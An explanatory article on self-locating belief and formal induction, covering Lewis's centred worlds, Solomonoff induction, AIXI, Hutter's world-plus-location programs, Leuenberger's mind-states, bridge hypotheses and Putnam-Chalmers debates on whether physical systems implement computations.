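# Which observer are you? Self-location in formal models of induction

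## Why a complete model of the world does not say which observer you are

Self-location is the task of finding out which observer you are, and where and when you are, given a description of your world. In ordinary life this is easy, because only one person sees what you are seeing now. It becomes hard when the description contains several observers whose situations fit your evidence equally well. Philosophers encountered the problem in the study of belief, and cosmologists encounter it in theories of universes large enough to hold many copies of the same observer. It also arises in the mathematical theory of induction, where an idealised reasoner may have an exact model of its world and still be unable to tell which part of the model represents it.

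### Knowing every fact but one's own place

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis described two gods who live in the same world and know exactly which world it is, so they know every proposition that is true of it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more, yet he would have learned no new proposition about the world.

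The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives the argument as follows. An adequate account of belief must include, for each god, a state of mind that he lacks and whose absence makes him ignorant. That state cannot be belief in a proposition about the world, because each god already believes every true one, and not believing a false one doesn't make him ignorant. So some beliefs are not beliefs in propositions about the world.

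One could object that the gods did miss a fact. There may be a second world, exactly like the first in every quality, in which the same two gods have traded places, and neither god knows which of these worlds he is in. Lewis granted the second world for the sake of argument and supposed that someone tells the god on the tallest mountain which world is his. That god still does not know which of the two mountains he lives on. The same reply applies to formal models. Adding a name tag to every inhabitant of a world model makes the model longer but does not help a reader who does not know their own tag.

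John Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, reached a similar conclusion using an example set in a supermarket. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he formed a belief that he could express only with the word "I". Replacing "I" with "John Perry" explains his behavior only if we add that he believed he was John Perry, which brings the "I" back. Perry also imagined two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. They could accept exactly the same sentences in it as true and still disagree about where they are.

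Philosophers still debate how special these words are. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintained that some indexicals are essential, at least in his original sense of the term. The formal problem requires only the weaker claim that a world model, like the campers' guidebook, stays the same wherever the reader is.

### Centred worlds and observer-moments

Lewis compared knowledge of the world to a map without a dot for "location of this map". Such a map can be entirely accurate, but nobody can tell from it where the map is. A centred world adds the dot. It consists of a possible world and a marked individual and time in it. The idea goes back to W. V. Quine, who considered a cat running from a dog and wanting to get onto a roof. A world with many similar cats may have one of them on a roof and another in the dog's jaws, so the cat's desire cannot just be for a world of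 that kind. The cat wants the world centred on a cat that is safe. Quine marked the centre with a point in space and time. Lewis noted that one could mark an inhabitant directly, which also covers the odd case of two cats in one place.

Self-location depends on the time as well as the individual. Lewis imagined an insomniac who lies awake all night wondering what time it is. He knows what sort of world he lives in, who he is, and that he spends this particular night awake. Considered as a person with a whole life, he has located himself completely. But a momentary slice of him, such as the one at 3:49 a.m., cannot tell itself from the other slices of the same night. Self-location therefore has to pick out an observer-moment, which is one observer at one moment, and a person who is awake all night includes many of these.

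Lewis said that "very little" changes when the possibilities are centred worlds. You spread your degrees of belief over centred worlds instead of worlds, and the rest of decision theory stays as it was. That seems right, but it supplies only the space of possibilities, and leaves open how to divide the probability of one world among the several centres inside it.

The philosopher Emily Adlam, in *Against Self-Location* (2024), thinks the main difficulty lies in this division. Suppose you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is. In each possible world you woke at exactly one time that morning, so the rival times belong to different worlds, and you can judge how likely each is from ordinary knowledge about sleep. Adlam calls this uncertainty only superficially self-locating. In a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, a man who believes he is Dr Evil receives a credible message that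 a subjectively identical duplicate of Dr Evil exists. Both men are in the same world, and no physical process places a person in one body or the other, so there are no statistics from which to derive the probabilities. Adlam calls this pure self-locating uncertainty and argues that no way of dividing belief between the possibilities is rationally compelling. Even if she is wrong about that, the two cases call for different treatment, and a reasoner who is unsure both of the world and of their place in it faces both kinds of uncertainty at once.

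### Solomonoff induction

The best-known formal account of ideal prediction is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It represents everything a reasoner has observed so far as a string of bits, called the observation record, and each hypothesis as a computer program that prints bits.

To define "program" precisely, we need to specify a machine that runs programs. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate any other. Given an interpreter for the other machine, followed by that machine's program, it produces the same output as the other machine would. One universal machine can therefore run every hypothesis that any computer could run.

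Each program then gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, explain the weights by way of random programs. If you type a program by flipping a fair coin for each bit, the chance of typing one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ. The prior probability of a record x is the chance that a program typed in this way prints something beginning with x:

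M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The probability that the next bit is b, after the record x, is M(xb) / M(x).

This is a simple case of Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the data, then rescales the results so they sum to one. A program that prints a definite string assigns the data a probability of either one or zero, so updating means eliminating every program whose output differs from the record and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

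Suppose only three programs print anything. A 3-bit program prints zeros forever, a 4-bit program alternates 0 and 1 forever, and a 6-bit program prints 0101 and then ones forever. Their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64. The record so far is 0101, which rules out the all-zeros program at the second bit, even though it is the shortest. The alternating program is two bits shorter than the other remaining program, so it has four times the weight, and their probabilities are now 4/5 and 1/5. The alternating program prints 0 next and the longer one prints 1, so the reasoner should expect the fifth bit to be 0 with probability 4/5.

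No algorithm can carry out the method over all programs, because none can tell in general whether a program will ever print another bit. The method is still of interest for what it would achieve. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a bound for mixtures of this kind. If the true source is deterministic and has prior weight w, the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong next symbols sum to at most ln(1/w) over all time. For a source with a 100-bit program, that is about 69.

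A standing objection is that simplicity depends on the choice of universal machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that a string of zeros is simpler than zeros followed by ones on a natural machine, but more complex on a "gruesome" one. Defenders answer that the priors from all these machines converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. Ebtekar and colleagues would rather limit the problem by giving the machine access to everything the reasoner already knows. Either answer may be good enough for prediction, but the first is less convincing for self-location, because two hypotheses that print the same record forever always keep their original ratio of weights, and that ratio depends on the machine.

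### One stream, with no address

Solomonoff induction takes only a record as input and outputs only a probability for what follows it. A program that prints your record might simulate a galaxy and read off the signals in one nerve, or it might use a compact trick that mentions no nerves. The method scores both by length and fit. Rathmanner and Hutter say explicitly that a hypothesis need not describe any meaningful underlying mechanism, and that good prediction does not require identifying the true one. The user never has to specify where in a world the record arises, because the method takes for granted that the record is theirs.

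A problem arises if we read the winning program as a model of the world. A program that generates a world prints that world's history, and your record is at best a tiny part of it. Ebtekar and colleagues make a related point about the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books. A short program can print the entire library, but directions to one particular book would be about as complex as the book's text, unless the library gives some books a privileged place. Likewise, the part of the world you see may need a long description even if the whole world has a short one.

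AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined by adding action to Solomonoff's method, has the same gap. At each step AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. It weighs all computable environments by the length of their programs, discards those that its history rules out, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. The theory places all the physics in the environment and the agent's own computation outside it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists this separation as one of the theory's shortcomings. AIXI is incomputable and its hypotheses are all computable, so it cannot consider that the world it is modelling contains itself or other agents of its own kind.

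*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes the boundary between agent and environment. Its agents hold beliefs about universes, each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together, and they predict their own actions as well as their observations. Reflective oracles, a mathematical construction that enlarges the set of hypotheses, allow these universes to contain other agents of the same type. But this appears to leave the problem of self-location roughly unchanged. The agent still predicts one sequence of its own actions and observations, and "its own" plays the same role as the centre in a centred world. If a universe holds two agents with identical histories, the reasoner needs a further rule for dividing its belief between them.

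### Five worlds and one observation

A small example shows how much a reasoner needs before it can update on a world model. The reasoner starts with five world models that have equal prior probability. They might be cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. The reasoner makes an observation, o, and checks each model against it.

| World | What it contains | Prior | After observing o |
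|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No agents | 1/5 | 0 |
| 2 | No agents | 1/5 | 0 |
| 3 | Agents, none of whom observes o | 1/5 | 0 |
| 4 | One agent who observes o | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 5 | One agent who observes o | 1/5 | 1/2 |

Eliminating three worlds leaves two with a combined probability of two fifths, and rescaling gives each a probability of one half. This arithmetic is trivial. The difficulty is in filling in the second column. A model of an automaton lists the states of cells and has no entry for "agent" or "observes o". The observation is a string of bits, or an experience, while the model consists of physical states, so the two are of different types. Filling in the column therefore requires already having a way to recognise an agent that observes o in a pattern of cells.

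The entry for a world of bare rock would be uncontroversial. But suppose World 2 contains a large, regular pattern whose states, under some fairly natural code, run through exactly the bits of o. If that pattern counts as an observer, three worlds remain and the probability of World 4 falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Suppose instead that the pattern does not count, and that the thing in World 5 turns out to be only a recording device that happens to store o. Then only World 4 remains, with probability 1. The physics of each world, its prior probability and the observation are the same in both cases.

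The example also avoids a second difficulty because each surviving world contains exactly one matching agent. If World 5 contained two, deleting the worlds without a match would still leave the same two worlds, and a reasoner would have to decide whether the extra agent makes World 5 more likely.

### Two worlds to carry forward

A numerical example makes this difficulty easier to study. World A has a program of L bits and contains one candidate, meaning one thing that the reasoner, with its evidence, might be. World B has a program of L + 3 bits and contains 1,024 candidates. Neither world contains any other observers. By program length alone, A starts with 2^3 = 8 times the weight of B, but B has 2^10 = 1,024 times as many candidates. Together, the two worlds give 1,025 centred worlds, so the reasoner is unsure which world is actual and, if the actual world is B, which candidate it is.

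The program for A prints the whole of A, not the view of one inhabitant, so we must extract an observation record from the generated world before we can say what the reasoner should believe. We must then match physical processes to experiences. This requires bridge hypotheses, which are revisable beliefs about which physical states go with which experiences or sensor data. If experience depends on computation, the match depends on which computations the cells or particles are running, and there may be no agreed test for that. We need to complete these steps before we can check whether B really holds 1,024 observers that the reasoner cannot distinguish from itself on its evidence.

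The candidates then need weights. Some rules assign them by counting observers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers in the actual world. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours worlds in proportion to the number of observers they contain. A rival approach gives more weight to candidates with shorter descriptions. The reasoner can then use the weights to predict its next observation, which may differ between candidates even though their records so far agree. It also has to act, and in World B 1,023 others may be making the same choice for the same reasons.

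## Writing down the observer's location as a program

A reasoner who predicts with a program that generates a whole world needs a second program to pick out their own observations. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, counts this second program as part of the theory. He starts from the trend in science towards theories that describe larger worlds. Astronomers first put the Earth at the centre of the universe, then treated it as one of eight planets, and later treated the Sun as one of billions of stars. Some physicists now add other universes. Theories with larger worlds have so far predicted better, but Hutter thinks this trend must end at some point, because a theory in which everything happens somewhere predicts nothing for an observer who does not know where they are.

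### A world program and a location program

The world program, q, runs on a universal machine and outputs a string u that encodes a whole universe. Hutter suggests imagining u as the data file of a detailed three-dimensional film that runs from the big bang to the end. The location program, s, takes u as its input and outputs one observer's record, o. If UTM stands for the universal Turing machine, then

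UTM(q) = u and UTM(s, u) = o.

Hutter uses a video camera as the observer to avoid disputes about human observers. The program s has to specify where the camera is, which way it points and what it can register. A colour-blind person and a person with full colour vision would therefore need different location programs, even if they watched a sunset from the same spot.

Suppose you have observed t bits so far. From the pairs (q, s) whose output begins with those t bits, Hutter's rule selects the one with the smallest value of

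Length(q) + Length(s).

To make a forecast, you let the selected pair keep running and read the bits that come after t.

The programs for Worlds A and B have L and L + 3 bits. Suppose reading out a candidate's record takes c bits in either world, and in B specifying which of the 1,024 candidates to read takes another 10. The pair for A has L + c bits and each pair for B has L + c + 13, so the rule selects A. But the rule gives no probabilities, so it doesn't determine how much the number of candidates in B should count in B's favour.

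### Why the location program has to count

One might think that only the world program matters, since s describes the observer and not the universe. Hutter's counterexample is Champernowne's number, which he uses in its binary form. Write the counting numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, and join them into one string:

11011100101110111...

A very short program prints this string, and every finite string of bits occurs somewhere in it. The string therefore contains your record, along with a complete record of any universe whose history is finite. If we ranked theories by Length(q) alone, the program would rank above every theory in physics.

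As in the Library of Babel, the difficulty is finding your record. Suppose the record is 1011. The eleventh number in the list is 1011, so "read the eleventh number" would locate it, but eleven in binary is 1011, so the address is the record itself. A shorter address exists here because 1011 also starts at the second digit of the string, but long records rarely have a much shorter address. There are 2^n records of n bits and fewer than 2^(n−10) addresses shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one record in a thousand has an address that saves more than 10 bits. Finding one copy would also not help you predict the next bit, because 1011 is followed by 0 in some places in the string and by 1 in others.

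Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, had already noted that a whole collection can be far simpler than its members. One line can define the uniform distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, but a single number drawn from it almost certainly needs infinitely many digits. Hutter's rule counts the information needed to pick out one member in Length(s). Including that term changes the Champernowne theory from the shortest of the candidate theories to the longest.

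### How long is your address?

If locating yourself in our own universe took a program this long, the rule would count against modern cosmology too, so Hutter roughly estimated the length needed. He took the current number of stars to be 10^11 × 10^11 and multiplied by three to include earlier generations. The program can sort these stars by formation date and identify the Sun by its place in the list, which takes log₂(3 × 10^22), or about 75 bits. Picking out one of eight planets takes another 3 bits, and one of 7 billion people another 33, for a total of 111 bits, or about 14 bytes.

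For comparison, Hutter guessed the length of a program that simulates the standard model of particle physics together with gravity. He allowed one page for the equations and their twenty or so constants, another for the meaning of the symbols, and a third for the underlying mathematics of numbers and sets. A working program would take around ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and he conjectured that the shortest one might be only a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. Even at this low estimate, the address adds less than 1% to the length of the physics program.

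The estimate is not sensitive to the astronomy, since a thousand times as many stars would add only 10 bits to the address. A more serious problem is that the 111 bits leave out the code that uses the address. A program that looks up a star in a list must first recognise stars in the raw data of the universe, then planets and people, and finally turn the state of one person's nerves into a string of bits. Hutter mentions that coordinates in space and time could replace the lists. By a similar rough calculation, picking out one cubic metre in a region 10^27 metres across takes about 269 bits, and one second in 14 billion years takes another 59. The total is still small, but it also leaves out the code that reads the nerves, and nobody knows how long that code is.

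The comparison also depends on having a long record. The rule doesn't require s to use u, so a location program could simply contain your record, using about one bit per bit of record. If the physics takes 16,000 bits, copying out a 10,000-bit record takes fewer bits than explaining it. A lifetime of sensory signals is far longer than that, so a theory that compresses even a small part of it can easily save more bits than the theory and the address take up.

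### Moving length between the two programs

The old dispute between the geocentric and heliocentric models shows how the two lengths trade off. Hutter takes as the record the astronomical tables available in 1600, which list where the planets appear in the sky as seen from Earth. A geocentric world program describes these appearances more or less directly, so its location program can be simple. A heliocentric world program describes orbits around the Sun, and its location program has to convert them into the view from a moving Earth. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would be better exactly when

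Length(q_geo) − Length(q_helio) > Length(s_helio) − Length(s_geo).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the geocentric model needs a 5,000-bit world program and a 200-bit location program, while the heliocentric model needs 3,000 and 700 bits. The heliocentric model then saves 2,000 bits on the world program and adds 500 on the location program, for a net saving of 1,500 bits. Neither model was perfect, so Hutter adds to each total the length of a table that corrects that model's errors. After Kepler improved the heliocentric model, its table was also the shorter one.

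The same information can also be counted as randomness. For a theory that only assigns probabilities, Hutter adds |log₂ P| bits, where P is the probability the theory assigns to your record. Suppose the record includes 1,000 quantum measurements, each with two equally likely results. If only one result of each measurement occurs, at random, the theory needs 1,000 extra bits to reproduce what you saw. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every result occurs in some branch of the universe. The world program then contains no randomness, but the location program needs 1,000 bits to specify your branch.

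### A program that runs every program

The extreme case is a world program that runs all possible programs. Schmidhuber (1997) described one in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*. It gives every second step to the first program on a list, every second remaining step to the next program, and so on. No program has to wait for another to finish, so the computer eventually reaches every moment of every computable universe. The world program is very short, and Schmidhuber pointed out that it is much shorter than a description of almost any single universe, because almost all individual histories are incompressible.

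Hutter turned this into a theory he could score with his rule. The universal program interleaves the outputs of all programs in one string. To find your record there, a location program must contain the program q that identifies your universe, a routine that separates that universe's output from the rest, and the original location program s. The program for our physics is therefore now part of the location program instead of the world program. The total length is Length(q) + Length(s) plus a constant, which covers the universal program and the separating routine.

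Suppose q has 16,000 bits, s has 1,000 and the constant is 500. The ordinary theory then takes 17,000 bits and the universal one 17,500, and this gap stays the same however long your record becomes. Applied strictly, Hutter's rule selects the ordinary theory, and weighting theories by 2^−length would favor it by a factor of 2^500. The two theories tie only by the standards of algorithmic information theory, which ignores constants of the kind that a change of universal machine can introduce. On a machine designed for the purpose, the gap could shrink to almost nothing or even change sign, and no observation would decide between the theories.

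The line between "world" and "location" is therefore partly a matter of convention. Hutter accepts a version of this, saying that there is no hard distinction between a universe and a multiverse. But he also suggests that a non-trivial world program in the best pair would be some evidence that an objective reality exists. That seems too hopeful, because a competing pair whose world program contains nothing specific to our universe is worse only by a constant that depends on the machine.

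Some online discussions go further and propose keeping the universal program as the world in every hypothesis. All learning then becomes learning where you are. Finding out the laws of physics is the same kind of discovery as finding out what day it is, and no world is ever ruled out, because every world is already running somewhere in the output. This is simpler in a way, and it leaves the predictions from total length unchanged up to the same constant. But it would change the answer given by a rule that first weighs worlds and then divides each world's weight equally among its observers. Before the change, Worlds A and B are rivals with 1 and 1,024 candidates. After it, they are two regions of one world with 1,025 candidates.

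In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a view on which you are a pattern not embedded in any world, so there is no self-locating information to specify.

### What the argument for Ockham's razor covers

Hutter's rule is a version of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the observations. He offers a derivation of the razor from what he calls the universal self-sampling assumption. Under this assumption, before you observe anything, each program of length at most M is equally likely to be the one that generates your universe, and M then grows without limit.

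This doesn't favour complicated universes, even though most programs of up to M bits have nearly M bits, because many long programs do the same thing. If the shortest program that fits your observations has l bits, you can add any string of up to M − l bits after its end, and the machine will never read the addition. That gives about 2^(M−l) programs with the same output. By a theorem of algorithmic information theory, the total number of programs that fit is not much larger. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) derives a bound of this kind: if the shortest program for a string has K bits, then at most a constant times 2^(b−K) b-bit programs print it.

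Suppose the shortest program that fits your observations has 20 bits and predicts that the next bit is 0, while the shortest one that fits them and predicts 1 has 25 bits. With M = 100, about 2^80 programs fit your observations and predict 0, and about 2^75 fit them and predict 1. You are therefore 32 times as likely to be in a universe that continues with 0, and the ratio is the same for any larger M. Hutter concludes that you are most likely in a universe equivalent to the simplest one that fits what you have seen. He cautions against trusting the shortest program alone, since programs that disagree with it can be nearly as numerous, and suggests keeping all the programs that fit and weighting them by length.

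For simplicity, Hutter's proof sets s to the identity, the program that copies its input unchanged. The observers in the proof therefore see their entire universe, so the question of where they are in it doesn't arise. The result supports a preference for short world programs, but not the new part of the rule, the penalty for the length of a location program.

One might extend the derivation using Hutter's assumption that the algorithms for the universe and for the observer are both random. If coin flips generate both the world program and the location program, a pair has probability 2^−(Length(q) + Length(s)), and the rule follows. But this is a substantive choice about what "a random location" means. Suppose one candidate in World B has an address of 2 bits and another has an address of 12. Random location programs favour the first by a factor of 1,024, while drawing a candidate at random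 treats them equally. UDASSA, an approach that weighs observer-moments by the length of their descriptions, explicitly uses random location programs. Hutter's version at least avoids having to define an observer, since it samples from every location, "living or dead", but the derivation does not establish whether this is the right way to sample.

### From a sensory record to a whole mind

The method also assumes that the observer's experience is a single string of bits that grows over time. This is true by construction for a robot that saves its camera feed to a file. For humans, Hutter suggests using the signals in the optic nerve and the other sensory nerves. He admits that people do not remember all of these, and proposes either recording them from birth or allowing for uncertain memories. A recording would give the theory a clean string to match, but no actual person has consulted one.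 If you ask which observer you are, you have to start from whatever is in your mind at the moment, which is not already encoded as bits.

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, raises a different objection to using signals from the sensory nerves. Damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the signals from the eyes stay the same. Leuenberger therefore replaces the sensory record with a "mind-state", an encoding of the whole brain's state. Unlike a typical random string of the same size, the mind-state of someone who really lived has a short description, because a program can generate the physical history of the universe and then extract that brain from it. The prior probability of a mind-state is roughly the weight of the history multiplied by the chance that a random program, given the history, outputs the mind-state.

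Leuenberger applies this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If simulated people greatly outnumber biological ones, then by simple counting you are probably simulated. Leuenberger's formula multiplies each group's size by a "substrate dependent factor", the average chance that a random program extracts one of its members' mind-states from the physical history. If there are 1,000 simulated people for every biological person, counting gives a 99.9% probability that you are simulated. But if the program needs 20 more bits to extract a mind-state from a computer than from a brain, the factor for simulated people is about a million times smaller, and the probability falls to about 0.1%. If it needs 20 fewer bits, you are almost certainly simulated. Leuenberger infers that Bostrom's argument overlooks the possibility that simulations are common but we are probably not in one.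 That is correct if we accept the formula, but nobody has calculated the factor for any substrate, and a change of universal machine could easily shift it by 20 bits. Leuenberger recognises the problem of unknown constants and suggests that researchers agree on one model of computation.

The same mathematics gives a weight that one mind-state should attach to the welfare of another. The weight is roughly proportional to 2^−K, where K is now the length of the shortest program that computes the second state from the first. To decide whether to have your brain scanned, destroyed and uploaded, you would compare the weight you give to your state after the upload with the weight you would give to your state two days later without it. The upload is acceptable if the ratio is near one and equivalent to death if it is near zero. Leuenberger compares egoism with utilitarianism similarly, by asking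 whether people's weights for others are close to their weights for their own future selves. An egoist could accept the algebra and still object that a short program from my state to yours may show that we are similar, but it isn't obvious why I should then count your welfare as my own.

The most troubling application is to artificial minds. If their substrate has an extremely low factor, the weight humans should give them approaches zero, and Leuenberger concludes that we could exploit them fully. Until someone has built such a substrate and calculated its factor, Leuenberger wants them to have appropriate rights. But engineers could lower the factor just by scrambling the layout of a computer's memory, which would lengthen the program needed to read the mind-state but leave the mind's processing unchanged. It is hard to see why scrambling the memory should make the mind's suffering matter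 less.

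## Matching physical processes to experiences

A location program has to turn physical states into the symbols of an observation record, but a world model supplies only particles, fields or cells. If a cell in an automaton switches between black and white, the automaton's rules don't determine whether black stands for 0 or 1, or whether the cell stands for anything. This is the mismatch of types from the five-worlds example, and a reasoner can overcome it only with a rule that links physical states to symbols.

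Matching physical states to the images they represent looks easy for a camera, because an engineer chose the rule. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, call such devices constructed computers, meaning that the designer fixes the map from physical states to logical variables before the machine runs. Brains, single cells and insect colonies have no such predefined map.

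### An agent that sees colours in a world of tiles

Bridge hypotheses treat the missing rule as something to learn. Online discussions of naturalized induction, in which the reasoner is a physical part of the world it models, explain them with an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai sees four colours at a time, which are cyan (C), yellow (Y) or magenta (M), and has to predict what comes next:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ????

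Cai supposes that the world is a three-by-three grid of white, black and grey tiles that change under fixed local laws, and that Cai is the black tile in the middle. Only the four adjacent tiles can affect it, so each group of colours probably shows the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order. Under Hypothesis A, cyan means black, yellow means white and magenta means grey, so the southern tile has been black throughout, the western tile has been white throughout, and the eastern tile has alternated between grey and white. Hypothesis A also includes laws that would produce this behaviour.

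Hypothesis B fits the same sixteen colours with simpler laws but a more complicated bridge, the translation from tiles to colours. The two hypotheses differ in what they imply about the tiles and about the colours Cai will see next. Cai can weigh them by adding the length of each hypothesis's laws to the length of its bridge. Suppose, for illustration, that A needs 40 bits for its laws and 6 for its bridge, while B needs 25 and 18. The totals are 46 and 43, and B's 3-bit advantage gives it eight times the starting weight of A. Suppose also that the probability of cyan as the next colour is 9/10 under A and 1/10 under B. If Cai sees cyan, the odds change from 8:1 in favour of B to 9:8 in favour of A. A second observation of the same strength makes them 81:8, which gives A a probability of about 91%.

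As with Hutter's world and location programs, the lengths of both the physics and the bridge have to count. If the bridge's length didn't count, the world could be a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some complex experience. If bridges had to be as simple as possible, however complex that made the physics, Cai would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states.

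### When the hardware changes

Bridge hypotheses also apply to the reasoner's own body. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and people had to examine other people's brains to learn that their own thoughts depended on the brain. An artificial reasoner might put itself under a microscope and find transistors with positive and negative voltages, but it would still need a hypothesis about which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its experience.

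Solomonoff induction and AIXI use a single fixed bridge: the agent perceives a 1 whenever the environment program prints a 1. Suppose AIXI is about to drop an anvil on the computer that runs it. It may predict the anvil's fall perfectly, but all its hypotheses also predict that it will perceive something afterwards. Adding programs that halt would not help much. If the instruction to halt when the anvil lands takes 20 bits, the program that includes it has about a millionth of the weight of the same program without it, and the agent's observations so far don't favour the longer program.

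Upgrades cause a similar difficulty. Cai might consider replacing its colour sensor with a chemical one, and it would then experience its surroundings as smells. It needs revisable bridges to form this hypothesis and judge whether the change would help, because a fixed bridge would only let it predict more colours.

A clever enough reasoner could probably learn to predict the effects of damage that it has already survived and recorded. If its picture has gone dark whenever something struck the camera, it can learn the pattern without any theory of its hardware. But its own record can't contain an earlier example of fatal damage. The relevant evidence comes from other machines that broke, and to use it the reasoner must believe that its experience depends on hardware like theirs.

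### Does a rock run every program?

A bridge hypothesis can be correct only if there is a fact about which physical states carry which symbols, and some philosophers deny that there is. Searle argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would run any program, including any that a brain runs. Searle accepts that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result, but he thinks a deeper problem would remain, because being a symbol is not a physical property like mass. In his view, a physical state counts as a computational state only relative to someone who assigns it that role.

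Hilary Putnam had argued in more detail in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument. Take an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. In seven one-minute steps the automaton goes through ABABABA. The rock never returns to exactly the same total physical state, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. Call the physical states it passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. Now define

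A = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇, and B = s₂ or s₄ or s₆.

Under this definition, the rock also goes through ABABABA. The same method matches the rock to the run of any other automaton that takes no input.

Chalmers replies that an implementation must also get right what would have happened in other circumstances. A slightly different gust of wind could have put the rock into a physical state that the definition doesn't mention. If the automaton has a rule that C leads to D but this run never reached C, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates the requirement with multiplication. Even if one run of a process matches 3 × 3 = 9, the process multiplies only if other inputs would have produced the right products.

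This requirement is weak on its own. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which runs through a fixed sequence whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we can match the clock's readings to the states the automaton actually went through, and with the dial at 2, to states it did not reach. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, and concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

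Adding inputs and outputs helps only a little. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and keeps a list of its inputs, a similar relabelling makes it implement the second.

Chalmers therefore uses automata whose states have parts, like the cells of a cellular automaton. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must interact correctly in every combination, including combinations that never occur. A relabelled rock cannot meet this condition unless every region stores the entire previous state of all the others. With only three parts, the storage triples at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. No realistic object could store enough to match even a fraction of a second of a brain's activity.

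That is a strong answer for objects in our universe, but a reasoner that considers every computable world can rely on it less. In an ordinary grid automaton, influence spreads by a fixed number of cells per step, so no pattern can keep growing exponentially. But other programs generate worlds whose space triples at every step, and these worlds would have room for the false implementations. Chalmers thinks a better definition should exclude such implementations, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each rule of the automaton, but he leaves the wording of that condition open. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) also gives physical conditions for computation. On its account, a rock does not compute its own trajectory because it lacks robust states that preserve the steps of an abstract process and a physical structure for reading and writing those states.

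### What the causal structure leaves undecided

Even with the right causal structure, one device can compute different functions under different readings, as *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) points out in a discussion of logic gates. Suppose a device has two inputs, and its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high means 1, the device is an AND gate. If high means 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same device is an OR gate. Both readings also give the correct output for every unused combination of inputs. For self-location, the bridge needs only one extra bit to specify which voltage means 1.

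Wolpert and Korbel prove that many physical systems perform infinitely many different computations, depending on the map. Their proof starts with a system that behaves as a universal machine, some of whose states encode a program together with its input. For any program, if you consider only the states that encode it, the system counts as a machine for that program. This result is less threatening than Putnam's because on any actual run the system starts in one state, and under the original map that state encodes one program.

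Deciding which maps to allow is harder. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defines implementation relative to a class of permitted translations of the physical system, and uses a neural network to show why the class matters. Researchers trained the network to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, where the relation within each pair was either "same" or "different". A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers could not find these intermediate results in any groups of neurons, but they did find them after rotating the space of the neurons' activity, a linear change of coordinates. Allowing only groups of neurons would therefore have missed a real implementation, but allowing any translation would make the definition vulnerable to Putnam's argument again. *Computation in Context*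 (2024) accepts that implementation is relative to a labelling scheme but argues that there can be non-arbitrary grounds for choosing one.

The dispute over unused possibilities is more serious for self-location. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. The trace is the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. Chalmers would reply that a trace is not enough, since a videotape of your life could go through the right sequence without being a mind. But he also mentions a difficulty that Tim Maudlin raised. Suppose part of a brain is idle for the next minute, and someone cuts a connection that would have mattered only if that part had become active. Everything that happens in the brain stays the same, so it is hard to believe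 the cut changes the person's experience. But the cut does change what the brain would have done, and on the causal account that is part of what makes the brain an implementation.

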